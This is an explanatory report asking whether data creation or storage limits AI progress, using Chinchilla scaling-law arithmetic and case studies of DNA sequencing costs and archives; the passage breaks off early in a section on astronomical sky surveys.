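# Is creating data, rather than storing it, the main limit on future AI progress?

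## What it means for data creation to limit AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from examples. A developer gathers a huge amount of text, runs it through a model on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. More computing power and more data have both reliably improved the result. Computing power comes from chip factories, while data come from many different sources. Someone has to create the data, for example by writing a sentence, pointing a telescope or steering a robot arm. The data must then be stored, moved to the chips and processed. Any of these steps could limit AI progress. The claim examined here is that creating new data is the main limit and storing it is a lesser problem.

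Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether chips or new data run short first. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, observe that OpenAI's GPT-4 came five years after the barely coherent GPT-2 and used 10,000 times as much computing. If only chips are scarce, that growth can continue for as long as chipmakers keep expanding, and forecasters can roughly predict it from chip orders. If new data run short first, forecasters need to know how fast people write and how fast instruments measure, and those rates have a very different history from the growth of computing. The two forecasts also overlap, because a shortage of data could limit how fast computing grows. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the 2024 paper, lists scarce high-quality text and scarce practice tasks among the possible limits on the growth of computing for training.

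### Four steps and a test

*Big Data* (Stephens, Lee and colleagues, 2015), which compares genomics with astronomy, YouTube and Twitter, divides the life of a dataset into acquisition, storage, distribution and analysis. This report calls these steps creation, storage, movement and computation. For example, someone writes a paragraph about mending a bicycle (creation). A web server and an archive each keep a copy (storage). A developer copies the archive into a data centre and feeds it to the chips (movement), which do arithmetic on it (computation). In this example, only the writing produces anything new.

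Each step can run short of capacity while the others have capacity to spare. Particle physicists use processors attached to their sensors to discard the vast majority of their raw data soon after acquisition, so they need little disk space for the amount they measure. Stephens and colleagues suspected that future analysis might be limited more by the hardware that moves data between storage and processors than by the processors themselves.

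People use "bottleneck" loosely, but economists have a stricter term, "binding constraint." *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) ties the term to standard economic models and provides a decision tree for finding the binding constraints on a country's growth. For AI, the binding constraint is the input on which one more dollar would add the most to progress, with the other inputs held fixed. If P is progress, x is the amount of an input and p is its current price, the binding constraint is the input with the largest value of (∂P/∂x)/p.

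An input limits AI progress only if one more unit of it would allow more progress. Labs cannot train models without disks, but if their disks still have room, another disk would not help, so storage is not the limit. The fact that AI needs an input is therefore very weak evidence that the input limits AI.

A developer that can freely buy both chips and data will shift spending between them until an extra dollar helps equally in either, and then only its budget limits progress. A particular input becomes the limit only when something prevents the developer from shifting money to it. Sometimes no more of the input can be bought in time. For example, a ten-year record of patients' health takes ten years to collect at any price, which makes it a physical limit, at least for a forecast that ends sooner. Other inputs are merely expensive. A lab that wants twice as many worked solutions from professional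 mathematicians can get them, probably for somewhat more than twice the money. A physical limit stops a trend, while a high price slows it and may fall when someone finds a cheaper method.

What AI laboratories spend money on is a rough guide to what limits their progress. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the top laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected them to spend more on data if it became the bottleneck. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a lab that copies existing text from the web pays almost nothing for the work of the people who wrote it.

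### Tokens, parameters and the Chinchilla law

Measuring the value of "one more" requires a few terms. A language model reads text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, or four bytes. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce its errors.

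Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. Training compute is therefore approximately C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this estimate with a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most about 10 percent.

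The same team, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each and fitted a scaling law to the results, meaning a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. A/N^a is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the training data is finite. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

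The team then tested the law by building Chinchilla, the model it is now named after. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. For the data term, 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which gives 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent (as a geometric average), while a perfect model would give it about 18 percent.

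DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its loss terms are 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data. A smaller model trained on more text would have made better use of that compute, so data was the binding constraint in the sense above. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

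The 2022 constants are off in a way that matters for this question. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published plot and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which members of the DeepMind team confirmed, and that the printed exponents had been rounded too much. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these, Chinchilla's size term stays at 0.08, but its data term falls from 0.16 to about 0.08.

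The 2024 constants change the conclusion. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute, so the two are easy to compare. With the 2022 constants, doubling the tokens would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.029 and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.018, so data is the tighter limit. With the 2024 constants, either doubling lowers the loss by about 0.017, so neither is the tighter limit. The comparison of 0.08 with 0.16 came from a fitting program that stopped too early, so it isn't evidence that data matters more.

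The work's practical rule, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has held up better than its constants. The original constants implied about 70, which conflicted with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, while the refit gives 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the rule also barely changes across interpretations of the models' sizes that differ by up to 15 percent.

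### Freezing one input

Suppose that no new text exists and a lab puts all its money into bigger models. As N grows without limit the size term vanishes, and the loss settles at E + B/D^b. If the lab instead freezes the model and adds text for ever, the loss settles at E + A/N^a. For Chinchilla, the formula gives:

| | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
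| Unlimited model size, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| 70 billion parameters, unlimited data | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Both unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Even a 0.08 drop in loss takes far more compute when model size and data grow together. On the 2024 constants, the size and data penalties together shrink as C^−0.178 under balanced growth, where C is compute, so halving their sum takes about 50 times the compute. Unlimited model size with Chinchilla's text held fixed would lower loss as much as balanced growth to about 60 times Chinchilla's compute. Unlimited text with its model size held fixed would match about 40 times.

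Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation for a dataset frozen at 300 trillion tokens, their estimate of the usable public text that humans have written. They found that progress would plateau after a gain equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute. Progress could therefore continue after a data freeze for about half the distance, in orders of magnitude, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Approaching the plateau would require much larger models, since each halving of the size penalty takes a model about seven times as large.

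How far can anyone trust such numbers? A bigger and bigger model on fixed text is exactly the lopsided case that researchers have measured least. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, which amounts to assuming that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta and found errors of several percent where size and data were most out of balance. Their repair is to raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

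L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

On the original Chinchilla measurements, k is fairly close to 1, so the correction is small. On the paper's two main sets of training runs, k is between 0.31 and 0.45. With the constants from those runs, the same calculation as before shows that unlimited model size on frozen data is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 90 for one set and only about 6 for the other.

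Any extrapolation is also uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for all the constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest run, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Every version of the formula has a plateau when data stop growing, but the height of that plateau is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

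### Why data need grow only as the square root of compute

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can divide it between model size and data. At the best split, shifting one percent from size to data does not change the loss, which happens when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. Together with C = 6ND, this means the best dataset grows as C^(a/(a+b)). If the two exponents are equal, size and data should grow at the same rate, and because compute is proportional to their product, each grows as the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text.

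Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how training data should grow with compute, and got powers of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Until then, labs had relied on a 2020 study's figure of 0.27, which meant that ten times the compute called for only 1.8 times the tokens. Labs using that figure had little reason to worry about running out of text.

The square-root rule applies to text, and only approximately. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects published powers for many kinds of data, ranging from 0.23 for one type of protein model to 0.66 for one type of multimodal model, which learns from several kinds of data at once. The paper also shows that a popular shortcut for estimating the optimal number of tokens gives a figure about 60 percent too high for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model. That error wastes only about 6.5 percent of the training compute,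 because the loss changes slowly near the optimum.

Labs also depart from the optimum on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. That ratio leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model trained on far more text is much cheaper to run. Epoch AI's table of open models up to July 2025 lists the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 214 tokens per parameter, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 at 484, counting only the parameters used for any given token. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train the largest models near the optimum, but they train smaller ones on about ten or twenty times as much text as the Chinchilla rule suggests.

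### Comparing two cost curves

The main limit on AI progress today may not be the main limit in ten years, because prices change. Computing prices have tended to fall by a steady fraction each year, so halving time is a convenient way to measure the decline. A price with a halving time of h months falls to 2^(−t/h) of its starting value after t months.

Moore's law is the best-known trend of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. People now usually give the doubling time as 18 months to two years. At 18 months, the number grows about a hundredfold in a decade. Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder of the disk maker Seagate, is the counterpart for hard disks, whose capacity doubled roughly every year in their best period. From 1990 to 2010 the price of storing a byte halved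 about every 14 months, or fell by a factor of nearly 400 per decade. Both "laws" describe what engineers have achieved and don't guarantee that the trends will continue, as the disk shortage of 2025 and 2026 showed.

Even if the cost of creating data falls faster than the cost of storing it, creation can remain the bigger expense for years, depending on the starting gap and how fast each cost falls. Suppose the cost of creating a unit of data halves every 6 months and the cost of storing it halves every 12. The ratio of creation cost to storage cost then halves every 12 months. (In general, if creation cost halves every g months and storage cost every h months, with g < h, the ratio halves every gh/(h − g) months.) If creation starts out a thousand times more expensive than storage, the ratio must halve about ten times before the two costs meet, which takes about ten years.

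The amount of data a lab needs also matters. Suppose a lab spends a constant sum on compute, and a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years. Its training compute then doubles every two years and, by the square-root rule, the best size for its dataset doubles every four. For its spending on data to stay constant, the price of a new token has to halve every four years. At Kryder's pace, the price of disk storage halves more than three times in that period, but the price of an hour of human writing has not fallen comparably.

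### Why bytes mislead

Comparing the costs of storing and creating data requires a unit. The byte works well for storage because a terabyte of poetry takes up the same disk space as a terabyte of random static. But it is a poor measure of what a model can learn, since a model can't learn anything from random static, and a duplicate file takes up as much space as the original without adding new information.

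The number of bytes stored can be a poor measure of how much training material there is, as video shows. Villalobos and colleagues count one second of video as roughly 30 tokens, the equivalent of 120 bytes of text. Stephens and colleagues projected that YouTube would take in 500 to 900 million hours of video in 2025 and need 1 to 2 exabytes to store it, or more than half a million bytes per second of video. On these figures, a byte of text carries over four thousand times as much training material as a byte of video. The 30-token figure is a crude assumption, but even if it were a hundred times too low, the ratio would still be over forty.

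Even within text, developers give some bytes far more weight than others. The training data for the model Chinchilla came to about 10.5 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Training went through the one gigabyte of Wikipedia text 3.4 times but covered only 13 percent of the 3.1 terabytes of computer code from the website GitHub. Each byte of Wikipedia therefore got 26 times the weight of a byte of code.

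The usefulness of new data also depends on how much data a model has already been trained on. Under the 2024 constants, a second batch of 1.4 trillion tokens would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.017 and a third by a further 0.008, though each batch takes up the same 5.6 terabytes of storage.

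## DNA sequencing: the cost of making data against the cost of keeping it

DNA sequencing is the best-documented case in which the cost of creating data fell faster than the cost of storing it. From 2001 to 2022, the cost of reading one human genome fell from $95 million to under $600, a factor of about 170,000. If storage were to replace creation as the main limit in any field, we would expect it to happen in genomics. Archives ran short of money and disks more than once, but these shortages seem to have had little effect on how much DNA people sequenced. From about 2018, the amount of new data the archives received each year grew slowly if at all, even though sequencing kept getting cheaper.

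Most sequencing machines can't read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratory staff break the DNA into short fragments. The machine reads each fragment as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and a computer works out where the fragments belong. Each letter is a base, and a human genome has about three billion of them. Machines make errors and the fragments come from random places in the genome, so laboratories usually read each position about 30 times. Sequencing one genome therefore produces 90 to 100 gigabases (billion bases) of raw data. A petabase is a million gigabases, an exabase is a thousand petabases, and a zettabase is a thousand exabases.

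### Three periods

From 1990 to 2004, the cost of sequencing a base halved every 19 months, while the cost of disk storage halved every 14. By the earlier formula for two falling prices, storage halved in cost relative to sequencing about every 53 months. The people who ran genome databases could therefore add disk space faster than the world's laboratories could fill it.

In 2005 a new kind of sequencing machine came on the market. Older machines used the biochemist Frederick Sanger's method and read a small number of DNA fragments at a time, while the new ones read huge numbers in parallel. The cost of sequencing a base began to halve every 5 months, while the cost of storing a byte on disk continued to halve every 14. With g = 5 and h = 14, gh/(h − g) is 70/9, so the ratio of bases a dollar could sequence to bytes it could store doubled about every 8 months. The 1000 Genomes Project, a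 survey of human genetic variation, deposited twice as much raw sequence in its first six months as GenBank, the main American archive, had taken in over the previous 30 years.

The best official prices come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Wetterstrand and LoTempio print the full series in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Some of its values are:

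| Date | Cost per million bases | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | $7.15 million |
| April 2008 | $15.03 | $1.35 million |
| October 2011 | $0.09 | $7,743 |
| April 2015 | $0.05 | $4,211 |
| July 2015 | $0.015 | $1,363 |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | $562 |

These figures make the second period look more like a single jump than a steady trend. Between January 2005 and October 2007 the price per base took about two years to halve. Over the next 27 months it halved about every three months. The change looks sudden partly because NHGRI left the new machines out of its curve until January 2008, although its centres had been using some of them before then.

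The cost of sequencing a genome fell much more slowly after 2011. From October 2011 to May 2022 it halved about every 34 months, and a large part of that decline came in one quarter of 2015, when the HiSeq X Ten system from the American manufacturer Illumina came into use and the price fell by two thirds. Without that quarter, the halving time is nearly five years. Over the whole series, from 2001 to 2022, the halving time averages about 14 months, which matches the earlier pace of disks. Nearly all of sequencing's gain on computing came in about four years, though people often show the NHGRI curve as proof that sequencing improves faster in general.

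### What the price of a genome includes

NHGRI estimated its price per genome by multiplying the cost of a million bases by the amount of sequence a human genome would need. For much of the period, the centres were mostly sequencing other species. In October 2005 the estimate for a human-sized genome was $13.8 million, while the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million over the life of the project.

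The amount of sequence needed per genome also rose. Sanger machines read fragments of 500 to 600 bases, and NHGRI assumed that reading each position 6 times was enough. The newer machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time, so NHGRI assumed 30 readings. This is why the price per base fell 26-fold between October 2007 and April 2008 but the price per genome fell only fivefold. Each genome also came with five times as much raw data to store.

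NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the sequencing machines, whose cost is spread over three years. It doesn't count project management, quality control, computing equipment or any analysis after the initial processing, so its cost curve would mostly exclude what a laboratory spends on disks.

The official series of sequencing costs stops in May 2022. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* had no later figures as of November 2026, so more recent prices come from the companies that sell the machines. In 2022 Ultima Genomics, a new American manufacturer, claimed it could sequence a genome for $100, at $1 per gigabase, according to the trade magazine GEN. Ultima Genomics (2025) then cut its price to 24 cents per million fragments and advertised an $80 genome. Illumina claimed a $200 genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics.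 PacBio (2026), whose machines read much longer fragments, lists a genome at $345.

None of these prices can be used to extend the NHGRI curve. The University of Michigan's *Advanced Genomics Core Among First to Launch Ultima Genomics UG 100* describes the $100 as the cost of "raw reagents" (the chemicals). Staff, sample preparation and the machine are extra. Ultima's largest 2026 machine starts at $1.25 million and can read over 60,000 genomes a year, according to BriefGlance's *Ultima Genomics Doubles Sequencing Output with UG200 Series Launch*. Spread over three years, the machine would cost about $7 per genome at a centre that kept it full, and over $400 at one that read 1,000 genomes a year. So a few very large customers do get the $80 genome, but most laboratories pay several times as much.

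### Did reading a base become cheaper than storing it?

In 2010 the obvious prediction from trends in sequencing and storage costs was that sequencing a base would soon cost less than storing it on disk. Archives would then have to discard most of their raw data, as particle physicists do.

Those trends imply that the costs of reading and storing a genome should have met around 2018. In July 2010, NHGRI's centres could read a genome for about $31,000. If the 100 gigabytes of disk needed for a typical raw file cost about $10, reading cost some 3,000 times as much as storing. If that ratio halved every 8 months, it would reach one in seven and a half years. But in 2018 a genome still cost over $1,000 to read and a few dollars to store.

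The gap has narrowed since, but it has not closed. The following comparison uses round prices for one copy of a 100-gigabyte file on a bare drive, at 3 cents a gigabyte in 2015 and 4 cents in 2026, after the disk shortage had pushed prices up:

| | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one genome | $1,000 | $100 |
| Disk for one copy | $3 | $4 |
| Disk cost as a share of reading cost | 0.3% | 4% |

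The two disk prices are for different classes of drive, so they are a poor guide to how much disk prices rose. The conclusion doesn't depend much on them. *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a price of about $2,500 for 223 terabytes of consumer drives. At that price, the disk for one genome would cost $1.10. Nearly all of the rise in storage's share comes from cheaper sequencing, and reading a genome still costs at least 25 times as much as storing it.

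In the table's figures, the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of about 13 relative to the cost of disk storage in eleven years, or by half every three years. Both costs were falling more slowly than before. Repeating the 2010 projection with these figures would have sequencing become cheaper than storage in about 2040, but that date is probably no more reliable than the earlier one.

Archives cost more to run than a bare drive in a drawer, because they keep several copies, replace failed disks and answer requests at any hour. NIH's *Council of Councils Working Group on Sequence Read Archive Data Report* (2020) puts the cost of keeping one copy of about 10 petabytes in a commercial cloud at $150,000 a month. At that rate, 100 gigabytes costs $1.50 a month, and the total passes $100 in under six years, or in about eleven if the file is compressed to half its size. The 2010 prediction was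 therefore wrong for a laboratory with a shelf of disks, but for an archive that promises to keep everything instantly available forever, storing a cheap genome can cost more than sequencing it.

### How the archives responded

The world's main store of raw sequencing data is the Sequence Read Archive (SRA), which the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) has run since 2007. Partner archives in Europe and Japan exchange data with it. In February 2011, when the price of sequencing a base was still falling by more than half each year, NCBI announced that the SRA would stop taking some kinds of data within weeks and all data within a year. NLM's *NCBI To Discontinue Sequence Read Archive and Peptidome* (2011) gives "budget constraints" as the reason. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then found the money, and NCBI announced that the archive would continue.

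The threat of closure had no visible effect on how much DNA people sequenced. NHGRI's centres had produced a total of 0.23 petabases by January 2011 and 0.58 petabases a year later, so they produced more in the year of the announcement than in all previous years combined.

By 2020 the SRA held 13.4 petabytes in its standard format, plus 23 petabytes of original files submitted by laboratories. An NIH working group projected 49 petabytes in the standard format by 2025 and warned that the archive would quickly outgrow its budget. When the group looked for something to cut, the largest item was the quality scores, which made up 60 to 70 percent of the bytes. A sequencing file stores a quality score with each base to record how likely the machine was to have misread it. A score takes about six bits and a base only two, because there are 63 to 94 possible scores and four possible bases. The scores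 are also harder to compress.

Deleting old records would not have helped much, because people kept using them. Users had requested half of the records in the previous six months or so, and only 1 percent had gone three years without a request. The group proposed keeping everything but making some of it slower to reach. The cloud providers would hold all sequences without their quality scores in "hot" storage, which responds at once, along with the more frequently requested half of the files with scores. The rest, including the original submissions, would go to "cold" storage, which is cheaper but can take 48 hours to return a file. NCBI's *Data Storage Model* describes the system that followed. Raw submissions are kept in cold storage, NCBI removes duplicates across its stores, and most users get a smaller format called SRA Lite, which has simplified quality scores.

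The SRA was also smaller than NIH had projected. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The GSA Family in 2025* that it held just over 28 petabytes in December 2024, compared with the 39 projected for that year. Their figure covers only published data, so some of the difference may arise because the projection counted data differently.

Japan's archive, the DDBJ Center, ran out of disk space. It normally keeps its own copy of the American and European files, but from October 2023 it copied only some of them, and from March 2025 it stopped altogether because of "a shortage of storage capacity". The shortage began well before the disk price rises of 2025 and 2026, so they can't have caused it. *DDBJ update in 2025*, by Ara, Kodama and colleagues (2025), describes a 50-petabyte storage system that the centre installed between March and May 2025. Full copying resumed on 9 February 2026,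 about nine months after the installation, which suggests that the centre had to do more than buy disks.

During the suspension, descriptions of the missing datasets stayed searchable in Japan, and DDBJ sent users to the American and European sites for the files. Japanese researchers had slower access and there was one fewer backup, but the data still existed and laboratories could still deposit new sequences.

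Storage was also a small part of genomics spending, even while it was causing these emergencies. Two cloud copies at $150,000 a month each come to $3.6 million a year. Deposits were then running at about 12 petabases a year, which would have cost around $85 million to produce at NHGRI's 2020 prices. So keeping two instantly available copies of everything collected so far cost about 4 percent as much as producing one year's new data. The archives struggled anyway, probably because sequencing and storage were paid for from separate budgets. A laboratory with a sequencing grant could fill NCBI's disks, and NCBI could not bill it for the space. A funder can fix this by moving a few million dollars, as NIH did in 2011.

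Better compression could shrink the problem further. Karasikov and colleagues built a searchable index of sequence data and estimated that all 67 petabases of public sequence would fit into 223 terabytes, or about 300 bases per byte. The index drops quality scores and sequences that look like errors, so it can't replace the originals. The compression works because raw sequencing data are so repetitive. A thirtieth reading of the same position in the same person adds almost nothing for a biologist or for an AI model trained on genomes.

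### Computation

A cheap genome is of little use until somebody analyses it, and some geneticists expected analysis to become the real limit. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, argued that sequencing and analysis have different cost structures. A sequencing machine is expensive to buy and cheap to run, so a centre lowers its cost per genome by reading more of them. With rented computing, twice as many genomes take twice as many processor hours, so the cost per genome stays the same. Analysis should therefore take up a growing share of the total cost as sequencing gets cheaper. They also pointed out that combining many small datasets can mean reprocessing all of them, which may cost more than repeating the sequencing.

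The argument about cost structures is sound, but it doesn't include an estimate of the future computing bill. Muir and colleagues had little data for one, since most published cost breakdowns left out the analysis. There is also a reason for optimism in their paper, because the time needed to match fragments to a reference genome had been falling about as fast as Moore's law would predict, mostly through better algorithms.

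Later measurements suggest that routine processing has kept up. A 2015 estimate implies that finding the differences between one person's genome and the reference took between 500 and 5,000 hours on a single processor. Ara and colleagues timed a standard version of that job on modern chips. It took just over three hours on a graphics chip from 2017, an hour and three quarters on one from 2022, and about an hour on a specialised Japanese chip. These chips have thousands of small cores, so they do much more arithmetic in an hour than an old processor did. Still, an hour or two on one chip costs little compared with $100 of chemicals.

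Interpretation is harder to speed up. Muir and colleagues observed that a centre can replace a sequencing machine with a faster one but can't do the same with its analysts. NHGRI's price excludes some work that depends on analysts, such as identifying and interpreting variants, and nobody seems to have a cost curve for that work.

Moving the data is also a substantial job. Yuan, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2025*, report that users downloaded 52 petabytes from the European archive in twelve months. If each base takes about half a byte after compression, the world's yearly deposits total between 6 and 9 petabytes, so the archive sent out several times as much data as it took in.

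### The forecast for 2025

"Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?", a 2015 paper comparing genomics with astronomy, YouTube and Twitter, projected how much DNA the world would sequence each year by 2025. It started from a world capacity of about 35 petabases a year, based on manufacturers' specifications for the machines then in use. Total output had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate the paper projected it would approach one zettabase a year by 2025. The paper also considered slower growth. From the same starting point, doubling every 12 months gives about 36 exabases a year, and doubling every 18 months gives about 3.6 exabases. The paper projected that between 100 million and 2 billion people would have had their genomes sequenced by 2025.

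Deposits in the SRA, by contrast, held steady at about 12 petabases a year over the previous five years, according to Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2023), who queried the archive's own records for *Growth of Publicly Available Genetic Sequencing Data*. Two snapshots of the collection support his figure. The SRA held almost 4 petabases in February 2016 (Muir and colleagues), and its European partner held 108 petabases, 67 of them public, in January 2025 (Karasikov and colleagues). The increase between the two dates averages nearly 12 petabases a year.

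Deposits may not have been quite so flat. Karasikov and colleagues also give a doubling time of 45 months for the European archive, which would mean about 18 petabases were deposited in the latest year. *Essential nucleic acid omics* reports that the SRA grew by only 25.6 petabases from 2012 to 2021. That is too low to be consistent with 12 petabases a year from 2018, perhaps because it leaves out restricted data. All of these figures imply growth far slower than a doubling every seven months. At 12 petabases a year, the archives would need about 80,000 years to collect a zettabase.

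Deposits understate total output because companies and hospitals keep much of their sequence data private. In 2015 the whole SRA amounted to about a tenth of what the world could sequence in a year. This makes total output hard to estimate, but even if only 1 percent of all sequence reached the archives, the world would be producing 1.2 exabases a year, about a third of the slowest projection. For the zettabase projection to have been right, the archives would have to be receiving only about one base in 80,000.

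Sequencing a zettabase a year would also be too expensive. At Ultima's launch price of $1 per gigabase, it would cost a trillion dollars a year. That is enough sequencing to read the genome of every living person 30 times each year, with some left over. The forecast allowed for other uses, such as repeatedly measuring which genes are active in a patient's tissues, but it is hard to see who would have paid for that much sequencing.

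The world almost certainly fell short of the lower figure of 100 million human genomes too. Sequencing that many, with each position read 30 times, would produce 9 exabases, more than 80 times the European archive's total for all species. It would have cost roughly $50 billion to $140 billion at NHGRI's prices between late 2015 and 2022.

### What held sequencing back

The main mistake in the 2015 forecast was to treat capacity as demand, which was understandable because sequencing had become cheaper and output had grown rapidly. Deposits held steady after 2018 even as the price kept falling. By NHGRI's figures, producing 12 petabases cost about $180 million in 2018 and about $72 million in 2022. If price had been what limited sequencing, researchers should have used the savings to sequence more. For the research that ends up in public archives, they seem to have sequenced about the same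 amount and spent less on it.

NHGRI's own programme shows how much sequencing output depends on funding decisions. Its sequencing budget fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020, but output still grew enormously because prices fell much faster. Then its large common-disease sequencing programme wound down. The centres produced 4.3 petabases in the year to November 2020 and 0.7 petabases the following year. The price per base hardly changed and the machines were no worse, but NHGRI had stopped paying for that much sequencing as its work became more spread out across smaller research groups.

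Even a well-funded sequencing project needs people's DNA. When NHGRI planned its disease studies in 2015, its working groups chose diseases partly by whether they could find tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. The centres had to report each sample's sex, ethnicity and disease status, and what the donor had agreed to. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe this sample-by-sample tracking as new to the programme, which had concentrated on the cost and quality of bases. Consent also limits how the data can be used later. Japan bars the use of commercial clouds for personal genomes, so DDBJ keeps them on separate hardware and grants access case by case.

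No source separates a shortage of samples from a shortage of money or interest, so it is difficult to say how much each mattered. A shortage of machines or disks seems an unlikely explanation. Two or three of Ultima's largest machines could produce as much sequence in a year as the world's laboratories deposit. Reading 100 million genomes in a year would take about 1,700 such machines, costing a little over $2 billion, and $8 billion to $10 billion of chemicals at the advertised price. Storing one copy of the results would take about $400 million of disks. A few governments could afford that, but they would also have to recruit 100 million people, get their consent, collect blood or saliva from each, and link the results to medical records good enough to learn from.

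## Sky surveys: telescopes, discarded data and full disks

Astronomers can forecast a telescope's output far better than geneticists could forecast DNA sequencing, because engineers fix the data rate when they build the camera. A sky survey photographs a large part of the sky, often many times over, and its designers know years ahead roughly how many disks it will need. Such forecasts worked very well for the first big digital survey. But the newest survey has already filled its disks by accident, mainly because of temporary files made by its own software.

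### What sets the data rate

For a survey with ordinary optical telescopes, the formula is simple:

data per night = telescopes × images per night × pixels per image × bytes per pixel

The number of images per night is the usable hours of darkness divided by the time each image takes, including the seconds spent reading out the camera and moving the telescope. Little of this can change after construction. The hours of darkness can't be extended, and a finished camera keeps the same number of pixels even if chips get cheaper.

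The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has the world's largest digital camera, with 3.2 billion pixels. Its ten-year Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) officially began on 29 June 2026, according to LSST:UK's *Complex data processing*. *Processing Every Image* (Slater, 2026), a talk that June from the observatory's data-management team, gives 600 to 800 images and about 10 terabytes a night, while the observatory's *Key numbers* page gives 20 terabytes.

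The higher figure goes back to the original design. *LSST* (2008) gives an estimate of about 15 terabytes of sky images a night, plus 5 terabytes of calibration images, which software uses to correct for the camera's flaws. The telescope would take two 15-second exposures on each visit to a patch of sky, so that software could compare them and remove flaws that appeared in only one. A ten-hour night has room for about 850 visits. At 8 gigabytes per exposure, those visits would produce about 14 terabytes, close to the 15-terabyte estimate.

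The lower figure makes sense if Rubin now takes one exposure per visit, as *Tuning the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) Observing Strategy* (2023) recommended. In that case, 600 to 800 images come to 5 or 6 terabytes, and 5 terabytes of calibration images bring the total to about 10. Slater gives only the total, so this breakdown is a guess, but file sizes support it. The 30,000 images in Rubin's latest test release took up 120 terabytes, or 4 gigabytes each. *Rubin Multi-site Data Movement for DRP Processing* (Yang, 2026) lists one compressed exposure as 3 to 4 gigabytes.

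### Planning for cheaper disks

Much of the early thinking about astronomy's data came from Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, and Alexander Szalay, who built the archive of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. Sloan photographed about a quarter of the sky from New Mexico. Its camera had 120 million pixels and produced 8 megabytes a second, according to *Designing and Mining Multi-Terabyte Astronomy Archives* (Szalay, Kunszt and colleagues, 1999).

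Szalay, Budavári and colleagues, including Gray, wrote in *Web Services for the Virtual Observatory* (2002) that astronomical data was doubling roughly every year. They attributed this exponential growth to astronomers building new facilities with better detectors, since each telescope produces data at a constant rate from the day it opens.

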